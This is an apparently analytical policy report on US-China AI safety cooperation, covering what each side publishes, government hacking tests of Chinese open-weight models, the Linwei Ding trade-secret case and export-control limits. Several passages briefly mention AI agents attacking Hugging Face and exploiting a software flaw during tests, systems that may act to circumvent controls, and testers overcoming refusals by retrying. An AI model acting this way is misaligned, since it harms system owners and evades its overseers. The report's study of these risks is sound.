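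A permissive action link (PAL) is easy to separate from the weapon because it makes the bomb harder to set off but doesn't make the explosion larger. RLHF can't be separated in this way because it changes the model itself. Closer AI equivalents would be a system that requires two people's approval before a powerful model can run, or one that prevents an agent from using certain tools without permission. Bucknall and colleagues mention special hardware to protect models from unauthorised access and tampering, which could form part of such a system.

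However, a coded lock only stops the wrong person from using a weapon, while an AI counterpart would also have to restrain a system after someone had legitimately turned it on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an authorised test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that reliably prevent an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, provided that the techniques reveal nothing sensitive. These would be closer to what is needed, but they would have to work on systems that may act to circumvent them.

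### Whether publication makes the fear pointless

Advocates of sharing can reply that most safety research is already published, so Chinese laboratories can read it. American and Chinese researchers also write many safety papers together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner on AI safety papers, although Americans wrote most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

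This is a good answer to anyone who objects to discussing a published paper, but it doesn't settle whether to share unpublished work. Companies probably haven't published all of their latest alignment research, since the Center for American Progress has called for its publication. A published paper may also leave out its authors' tacit knowledge.

A similar argument is that Chinese researchers will discover whatever is not published on their own. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. Publication also weakens the case for an agency, because China gains little safety from receiving papers it already has. The agency would have to add something else, such as help in choosing which methods to use.

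### Whether a safer rival is a stronger one

The other reply is that Americans should want Chinese models to be safer even if China shares nothing in return. The Center for American Progress makes this argument for alignment and control research, and adds that Chinese companies might build the methods into the open-weight models they release to everyone.

How much Americans would benefit from sharing a safety method with China depends on the danger it addresses. A method that keeps a model under its developer's control would protect Americans from an accident that begins in a Chinese laboratory. A filter against misuse would help less, because the Chinese government can switch it off in its own systems, and people who download an open-weight model can run it without the filter or train the model not to refuse requests.

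RAND raises a serious objection to this reply. Reliable, controllable AI is also more useful in business and war, so safer technology might make China a stronger competitor. China might also deploy military systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis.

The relative-gains objection is right about methods that make systems more reliable in general, including much of alignment training. It is much weaker for safeguards that only restrict a system. A classifier that blocks requests for help designing weapons is no use to a weapons programme, and an approval step slows an agent down. An alarm that detects deception could have some military value, but it might also prevent an accident that both countries want to avoid.

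Whether sharing research on general reliability reduces risk depends on whether the rival would use the system anyway. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that China would deploy an unreliable military system and a 10% chance that the system, once deployed, would cause a serious accident, so the overall risk is 3%. If American research cut the chance of an accident after deployment to 4%, sharing it would reduce the overall risk unless the chance of deployment rose above 75% (0.75 × 4% = 3%). Risk compensation, in which China becomes more willing to deploy the system because it is safer, would have to be very strong to cancel the benefit.

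The calculation leaves out the military value of a system that works as intended. For weapons, that value could easily outweigh a small reduction in accidents, so the United States has good reason to withhold methods that mainly make weapons more dependable. Chatbots and coding agents are different because Chinese companies already sell them. Withholding a safety method would do little to keep those products off the market, and the main drawback of sharing it would be stronger commercial competition.

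## Whether the exchange would be one-sided

An American official deciding whether to share a safety method with China would want to know what China could offer in return. That depends partly on what each country publishes, since neither has to trade for what the other has already published.

### What each side publishes

Leading American laboratories mostly keep their models' weights secret, but they publish a lot of safety research and issue system cards, which describe how a developer tested a new model and what risks it found. Leading Chinese laboratories release weights and technical papers, but critics say they publish far fewer safety tests.

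GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, fits the criticism. The US government's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared its own results with Z.ai's in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). According to CAISI, Z.ai reported scores for general abilities such as coding, but none for hacking, safeguards or resistance to attackers who try to hijack an agent.

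Wider surveys show a gap between companies as much as between countries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of the rest, partly because the others disclosed so little. The lower-ranked companies included Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek from China and xAI and Meta from the United States. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral) got a failing grade. The same three American companies led, but none of the nine companies graded got better than a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

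These grades are better evidence of openness than of safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a questionnaire that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would get poor grades.

Chinese practice has changed somewhat since the summer. In September and October, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for hacking, and a new safety department at ByteDance. But these steps concern how companies handle their models, which is different from publishing test results.

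Chinese testers outside the companies publish more, but often without naming the models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. That November, it published its security results for coding models in full for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests found high risks but that most of the published results were anonymous. A foreign reader could therefore learn that some Chinese models posed high risks without learning which ones.

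Major developers have become less open about their training data and the size of their models. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index. This decline makes the usual picture of American openness seem a little dated, though the average doesn't show which country's companies had the larger drop.

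### What open weights allow without an agreement

The other side can learn much more from a model's weights than from a system card. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. The developer, Z.ai, never saw CAISI's questions and couldn't limit how many it asked. CAISI got this privacy without needing permission, while testers of closed models would need something like a secure enclave, which is meant to provide similar privacy. A Chinese institute that wants to test a closed American model has to send its questions to a server it doesn't control.

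American and British government institutes have tested several Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers that model and GLM-5.2. In July, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In several of the tests, the model has to write exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.

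| Model | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the best US models overall (CAISI) | Occasional refusals, which testers overcame by trying again (UK AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall, level with a US model released 6 months earlier (CAISI); in hacking, 4 to 7 months behind (UK AISI) | Refused most openly malicious requests but none of 10 exploit-writing tasks (CAISI) |
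| Kimi K3 | 32% on an exploit-writing test, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI) | Did not prevent attempts at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI) |

The institutes could also check what the developers claimed. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its own list of tests in advance and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test, so DeepSeek may well have reported accurate scores from tests that favored its model.

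CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese models, but the British results are similar. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on its own short hacking tasks. The lag was nearly seven months on longer simulated attacks, but that evidence is weaker because there were fewer tests.

In one of these simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, whose weights were not due out until later that month, so even government institutes seem to have had less freedom without the weights.

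Anyone with the weights can also study a model's inner workings, train it further or strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. But the weights don't come with the training data or the code for preparing that data and training the model, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out.

### What China keeps to itself

Beijing may also restrict what Chinese companies give away. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train, or ranks in the global top ten. Four Chinese models already exceeded the size limit, though none was thought to exceed the training limit.

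The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover technology that is already public, and that the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. The draft would let Beijing stop a particular open release, though it doesn't look like a plan to end open release altogether. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and on 20 November Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the rules as unsettled.

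The draft also suggests what China would not share. It would ban the export of advanced agents used in defence or core government systems, and of models trained on "core data". Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, defines this as data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order. Americans could therefore download every open Chinese model and still know little about the systems the Chinese state runs. The United States also has classified AI work, so neither side is likely to share such systems.

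Even Chinese safety bodies can be hard for outsiders to learn about. China launched its self-described counterpart to the Western safety institutes in February 2025, and four months later the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little about it had been publicly reported. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. If so, Chinese researchers may not be free to share findings even when they want to.

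RAND noted that Chinese AI regulations require some form of incident reporting. But those reports go to the Chinese government, so they would help the United States only if China shared them.

Software flaws are a harder case because China's 2021 vulnerability rules require companies to report them to the government first, so officials can learn of a weakness while users are still exposed to it. If the maker of the software that OpenAI's agents exploited in July had been Chinese, Beijing could have known of one flaw about seven weeks before the public did, and could have used that time to protect its own networks or attack other people's.

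The rules also discourage sharing in the other direction. Microsoft already withholds attack code from security companies in countries with such requirements, and an American laboratory would have the same reason to hold back an unrepaired flaw. The draft export controls would add another obstacle by requiring a licence for some AI tools that find flaws.

### Who would gain more

Open weights give American sceptics a good argument that an exchange would favour China. The United States can already test released Chinese models in private, so a joint test of one would add little. China can't do the same with the best American models, so it would learn a lot from a joint test of one. If a deal to test one model from each country is worth 1 unit to the United States and 5 to China, then under Grieco's formula the United States should refuse at any k above 0.25 (1 ÷ 4), a very low threshold. Chinese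 companies have weakened their government's bargaining position by giving their models away.

From the Chinese side, the same facts look like giving without getting anything back. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed while China apparently shares its best with everyone. That is broadly fair, but Americans do offer something comparable. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and NIST found that in the month after its release, users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking less than 5% as often as gpt-oss over the same period.

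Chinese companies release weights mainly to win users and investors, but the releases can still be valuable to Americans. American businesses benefit most, because they get cheap models. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per solved task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Prices may not reflect real costs, but American laboratories could probably learn something about efficiency from a company that charges so little. They have less to learn about capability from models that trail their own. People who defend American networks might prefer that a capable hacking model with removable safeguards not be released at all.

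Others think an exchange would leak little information because the two research communities are already so open to each other. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Companies have also carried knowledge in both directions. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere, but American ventures like this one also significantly boosted China's technology industry.

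This view gets weaker as developers disclose less, because more of what an exchange contained would then be new to the other side.

Beijing also fears that cooperation would favor the other side. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites attendees who said that the American delegation went to the 2024 Geneva talks with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A country that is behind can reasonably suspect that a leader who proposes joint caution wants to stay ahead.

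### One exchange, item by item

Suppose that each government brought the same five items to a round of the dialogue. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Item | What China learns | What the United States learns | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scores for released models | Little, since CAISI publishes American scores | Little, since CAISI can run Chinese models | Neither |
| Questions from a private test | How American testers measure danger | How Chinese testers measure danger | Probably China |
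| A method for improving safeguards | How to make its hosted models harder to misuse | Perhaps a cheaper or different method | Probably China |
| Notice of an accident | That an intrusion was not an attack | The same | About equal |
| Results for an unreleased model | Where the best models are heading | What anyone may soon be able to download | Depends on the model |

The first item is almost worthless to both sides. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it also published the exploit-writing score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (57%, measured with some safeguards switched off), so Chinese officials can already read it.

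The United States might give up more than China if the two shared their private test questions. Both sides' questions would lose value once developers could train on them, but CAISI's private tests have exposed weaknesses that a developer's chosen benchmarks missed. Sharing a safeguard method with China would also give Americans limited protection, because people who download an open model can often remove its safeguards.

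The last item is the United States' best reason to make a deal. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Since nobody can recall released weights, a warning is most useful before release. If China reported a month early that a new open model could reliably complete the simulated network attack, American companies would have an extra month to repair their systems. China would gain less from a warning about a closed American model, because the developer can still restrict access, but it would learn what its own laboratories might soon achieve.

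Exchanging several items could therefore be fairer than exchanging any one of them. For example, the United States could offer a safeguard method, and China could offer early results for its open models.

### What would show whether each side keeps its word

There is little evidence for predicting reciprocity, since the two governments have exchanged hardly any technical information about AI safety. The most useful evidence would be whether either government reports accidents that the other hasn't already noticed. If China sent notices only after American companies had detected an intrusion, the sceptics would have a strong case, as would Chinese sceptics if American notices followed the same pattern.

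CAISI could check early results for an open model fairly easily once the weights were public, by running the same test and comparing the scores. China could not check results for a closed American model this way, so Beijing would have to take more on trust on this item.

American compliance isn't guaranteed either. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. In a joint programme, Beijing could easily mistake such a delay for bad faith.

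There is at least some Chinese interest in comparing results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group on AI safety, has suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluations. The two governments could try this with little effort by separately running the same public test on the same open Chinese model. They would find out whether they can agree on a score while revealing almost nothing about either country's secrets.

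## Trade-secret prosecutions linked to China and their effect on policy

A joint agency would pass on only what its members had agreed to share, but much of the American distrust of China comes from trade secrets taken without permission. The best-known case in AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in California in 2019.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding helped develop the software for Google's data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text and screenshots from the company's internal website into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors charged 105 of these documents as trade secrets,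 according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* lists trade secrets about engineering and none about safety research. They include details of Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

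While still at Google, Ding looked for work in China. In June 2022, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. At an investors' event in Beijing that November, he promised in his slides to replicate Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. While Ding was away, an intern swiped his badge at Google's offices so that he would appear to be at work.

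The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but The Wire China's account of the trial is less flattering. In early December, Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files and questioned Ding by video call, apparently without realising that he was in China. They had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents and closed the case. They cut off his access only at the end of the month, after someone outside the company told them about the Beijing presentation. Google's monitoring software had difficulty detecting the copying because pasting text into notes removed the labels it relied on.

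It is unclear how much China gained, if anything. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. They said the documents would let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer. An expert for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. FBI agents searched Ding's home the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing, so he had little chance to try.

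### What prosecutors have to prove

To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and that it was valuable because others didn't know it. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant knowingly took it without permission, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and either intended to harm the owner or knew that the theft would do so. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected its documents properly, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them.

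Economic espionage also requires a stolen trade secret, and the defendant must have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for trade-secret theft. The foreign government doesn't have to be involved. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria made this clear when he refused to dismiss the espionage charges before Ding's trial.

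In January 2026, a jury took about three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The evidence for espionage included his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also said he had intended to help two state-controlled organisations.

Ding applied to the talent plan in late 2023, but his uploads had ended that spring. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December, as part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft. On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven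 theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Chhabria granted this acquittal because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files. The ruling leaves open whether Ding meant to help it later.

The evidence was stronger in a case about turbines. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a former General Electric engineer, for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Like Ding, Zheng had set up businesses in China and cited national policy when seeking support. But he had also asked Chinese local governments for money and sent the stolen secrets to his business partner.

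Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports. The sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In theft cases, the recommended range depends heavily on the financial loss, so such a low range suggests that prosecutors had not established a large loss.

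The government is appealing against the espionage acquittal and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, so either could be overturned.

### Other cases in AI and related technology

Few of the prosecutions linked to China concern AI itself, so the table also includes cases involving self-driving cars, computer chips and military sensors. It leaves out cases of alleged chip or server smuggling because they come under export law.

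| Outcome | Defendant | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea, 2020 | UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker | Memory chips designed by the American company Micron |
| Guilty plea, 2022 | Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer | Self-driving cars |
| Guilty plea, 2025 | Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California | Sensors for detecting missiles |
| Convicted of theft, acquitted of espionage, 2026 | Linwei Ding | AI chips and data centres |
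| Acquittal, 2024 | Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chip maker | The same Micron memory chips |
| Charged in 2023, about five years after he left for China | Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer | Software for self-driving cars |

In all of these cases, the secrets allegedly left the company that owned them through current or former employees. None of the cases involved an official exchange between governments or concerned safety research.

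Zhang was sentenced to 120 days in prison and Gong to 46 months, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Prosecutors can get a long sentence for theft, as they did for Gong, without proving a link to a foreign government.

Cases against Chinese companies can be especially hard to finish. In July 2026, a few days into the trial, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old case accusing Chinese steel companies of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*.

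### The China Initiative and its effect on scientists

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, counted 77 cases for MIT Technology Review. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both crimes in Ding's case. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. That figure makes the programme look somewhat weaker than it was, because many of the other defendants were abroad and American courts could not try them.

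The cases against academics were the least successful. Prosecutors mostly accused them of hiding Chinese connections from universities or funding agencies, rather than stealing secrets. They dropped the charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree, and in 2024 an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences.

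The programme also prosecuted real spying. In 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal secrets about aircraft engines. Xu had gained access to engineers from American companies by having them invited to speak at a Chinese university. This is the most relevant case for a joint agency because the spying was disguised as an exchange between experts.

Guo and colleagues counted 148 defendants, of whom 130 were of Chinese heritage. That could reflect bias, Chinese recruiters' choice of whom to approach, or both. Suspicion of bias has continued since the programme ended. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case proceed, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded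 jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them. An Asian American scholars' organisation distributed the survey, so people with strong worries may have been more likely to answer, and several of the failed cases were in the news at the time. Even so, the percentages are high given that most respondents had no connection to any prosecution.

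### Changes in policy

American policy has moved towards measures that don't require a criminal conviction. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions on foreign people and companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must threaten American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and its associates, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

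On 19 October, two months after Ding's partial acquittal, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities, which it could do without proving in court that Ding meant to help Beijing. One of the four was MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and the other three had links to MiraclePlus (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

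The sanctions on MiraclePlus are somewhat hard to reconcile with the trial, because prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived the programme by presenting Google's technology as his own and inventing a reference from a Google vice-president. But his slides promised to copy Google's platform, so the investors had at least some reason to ask questions.

China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised "necessary measures". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen a month later and discussed AI.

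In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress also barred people who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes from working on federally funded research projects. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor to the China Initiative, but it did not become law. A defence law passed that December bars most citizens of China and three other countries from the non-public areas of American nuclear weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver.

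It is hard to say how much of this came from the prosecutions, because officials already had many other reasons to distrust China, including large-scale hacking. The prosecutions' effect on security at AI companies is also unclear. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects and introduced fingerprint checks. It linked the faster pace of these changes to the release of DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's suspicion of distillation, which does not involve employees copying documents.

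The effect on hiring is similarly uncertain. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 86% of respondents said recruiting top international students was harder than five years earlier, but the pandemic and stricter visa rules probably also contributed.

### What the cases imply for a joint agency

Opponents of a joint agency could cite the Ding case as evidence. Ding's list of prospective customers included CAICT, the government think tank that also runs safety evaluations of Chinese models. Its inclusion doesn't show that CAICT wanted the technology or knew where it came from. But the staff a Chinese body sends to a joint test may well have colleagues who work on making AI more powerful, and the agency could not easily stop the two groups from talking.

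The case also shows that people can pass on knowledge without taking files. In August 2022, the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal website, and whether there were confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that there were for the documents, but that "knowledge is not" restricted once someone leaves the job. An agency would have the same trouble with any tacit knowledge that visiting evaluators picked up.

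The case is much weaker evidence against sharing reports or test results. Ding had worked at Google for years and could read internal documents as part of his job, while a foreign evaluator might see only a model's answers to agreed questions. Refusing to send China an accident report would not have stopped him. To prevent a similar theft, Google would gain more by investigating when an employee's badge is in California but his laptop is in China.

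No AI prosecution has involved an official exchange, which supporters of an agency could cite, but there have been hardly any such exchanges to steal from. Court cases also cover only the thefts that someone noticed, and Google missed most of Ding's for over a year. We therefore can't estimate from the prosecutions how often a joint test would leak. The Xu case does show that an intelligence service will use a technical exchange as cover, so inviting experts to visit each other's laboratories would be riskier than exchanging written results.

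An agency would also have to protect its employees. American scientists who speak Chinese would be particularly valuable in a joint test because they could read the other side's records and notice omissions in translations. Many of them are of Chinese descent, and the survey suggests that a lot of those scientists would hesitate to take the job. It would help to give each employee a written list of what they may disclose, approved by the government and by the company that owns the information. Both trade-secret crimes require that the defendant acted without permission, so an employee who kept to the list would have a strong defence. The list would also make it easier for prosecutors to prove that someone had disclosed more than it allowed.

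## How export-control law limits joint safety work

An agency employee who has a company's permission to share its information has a strong defence against a trade-secret charge, but may still break export-control law by sharing it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern the export of American goods, software and technology, especially those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so companies tend to be careful even where the rules are vague.

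### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad, but most of it needs no export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes being "subject to the EAR" from needing a licence, which depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. The Commerce Control List names the more sensitive items. Anything else subject to the EAR is classified as EAR99, and exporters can usually send it to China without a licence unless the recipient or use is restricted.

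The export-control statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, according to law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Information that doesn't meet this definition is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A test score or a bare accident notice would normally be outside them, since nobody could build anything with either. A description of how a developer trained its model is much more likely to count as technology.

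An export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the country, but telling a foreigner something in a California office can also be one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

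Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology can be released when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when people exchange it orally or in writing. A Chinese evaluator could therefore receive a deemed export by looking at an engineer's screen. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* notes that the rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or to protected people such as refugees. Many Chinese researchers at American laboratories therefore don't need a licence to see the same material as their American colleagues.

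### Published work and fundamental research

The EAR exclude published information, so an American may discuss a public safety paper with anyone in China. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, as long as the author intends to make it public if a journal accepts it. American and Chinese researchers can therefore exchange drafts of a joint paper without applying for a licence.

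The other important exclusion is for fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national-security reasons. It covers the results of the research but not controlled material used in it. If a company lent a university an unreleased model, the university's published findings could be exempt, but the company's confidential training methods would not be.

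These exclusions suit universities much better than a joint testing agency, because they depend on publication, and good test questions must be kept secret. An agency could legally share its private test questions if it posted them online, but they would then be useless as a test. The rules are also less clear for a sanitised report that only governments may read than for a public one.

### Which Chinese organisations are on the Entity List

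The Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. For most of the Chinese AI organisations on it, the requirement applies to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items that other Chinese organisations could receive without a licence. The additions most relevant to AI are listed below, with the US government's stated reasons.

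| Added | Organisation | American reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran |
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, iFlytek | Surveillance and repression in Xinjiang |
| 2020 | Harbin Institute of Technology | Obtaining American items for military use |
| January 2025 | Zhipu, now known as Z.ai | AI research that helps the Chinese military modernise |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Developing large AI models and chips for defence |

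The BAAI listing is especially awkward for safety work because the academy co-hosted a 2024 meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines that AI systems should never cross. Such a meeting remains legal. A listing restricts what people can send or tell an organisation, but they can still talk to it, read its work and publish papers with it.

That is why CAISI, the American testing institute, could download and test GLM-5.2 even though Z.ai is on the list. But if a CAISI evaluator told Z.ai's engineers about an unpublished way to improve the model, the conversation could count as an export that needs a licence. Licences for listed organisations are often hard to get because BIS reviews many applications with a presumption of denial.

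Universities generally expect academics to check partners against such lists and consult the Commerce Control List. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these tools deal with the features of a particular technology. A researcher can easily find out that BAAI is on the list, but will get little help deciding whether an elicitation method counts as controlled technology.

### The permission for standards work

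In international standards bodies, engineers from rival companies agree on matters such as how phones connect to networks. After Huawei was listed, Americans in these bodies could not be sure what they were allowed to say in front of its engineers. In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security authorised the release of specified items to listed organisations for standards-related activities. The items are mainly technology and software with few or no other controls, plus some encryption.

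The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) later revised the permission. The regulations currently do not cover information for standards-related activities, provided there is an intention to publish the resulting standard.

This is probably the most useful existing provision for an agency. American and listed Chinese experts could work out a common incident form or a procedure for running tests, including how to check whether a laboratory follows it, and publish the result. They could not use the provision to exchange a secret set of hacking questions.

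### Subsidiaries of listed organisations

BIS traditionally did not extend a parent company's listing to its legally separate subsidiaries, and a large Chinese company may have dozens. On 30 September 2025, BIS published an affiliates rule that would extend it. According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the rule would cover foreign entities in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS would add stakes together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a laboratory and another owned 20%, the rule would cover the laboratory. The rule would not automatically apply if a listed company owned 49% and controlled the board.

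The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year in November 2025, after a trade agreement with China, and then extended the suspension without changing or withdrawing the rule (Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026)). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the wider truce, in which Beijing agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports.

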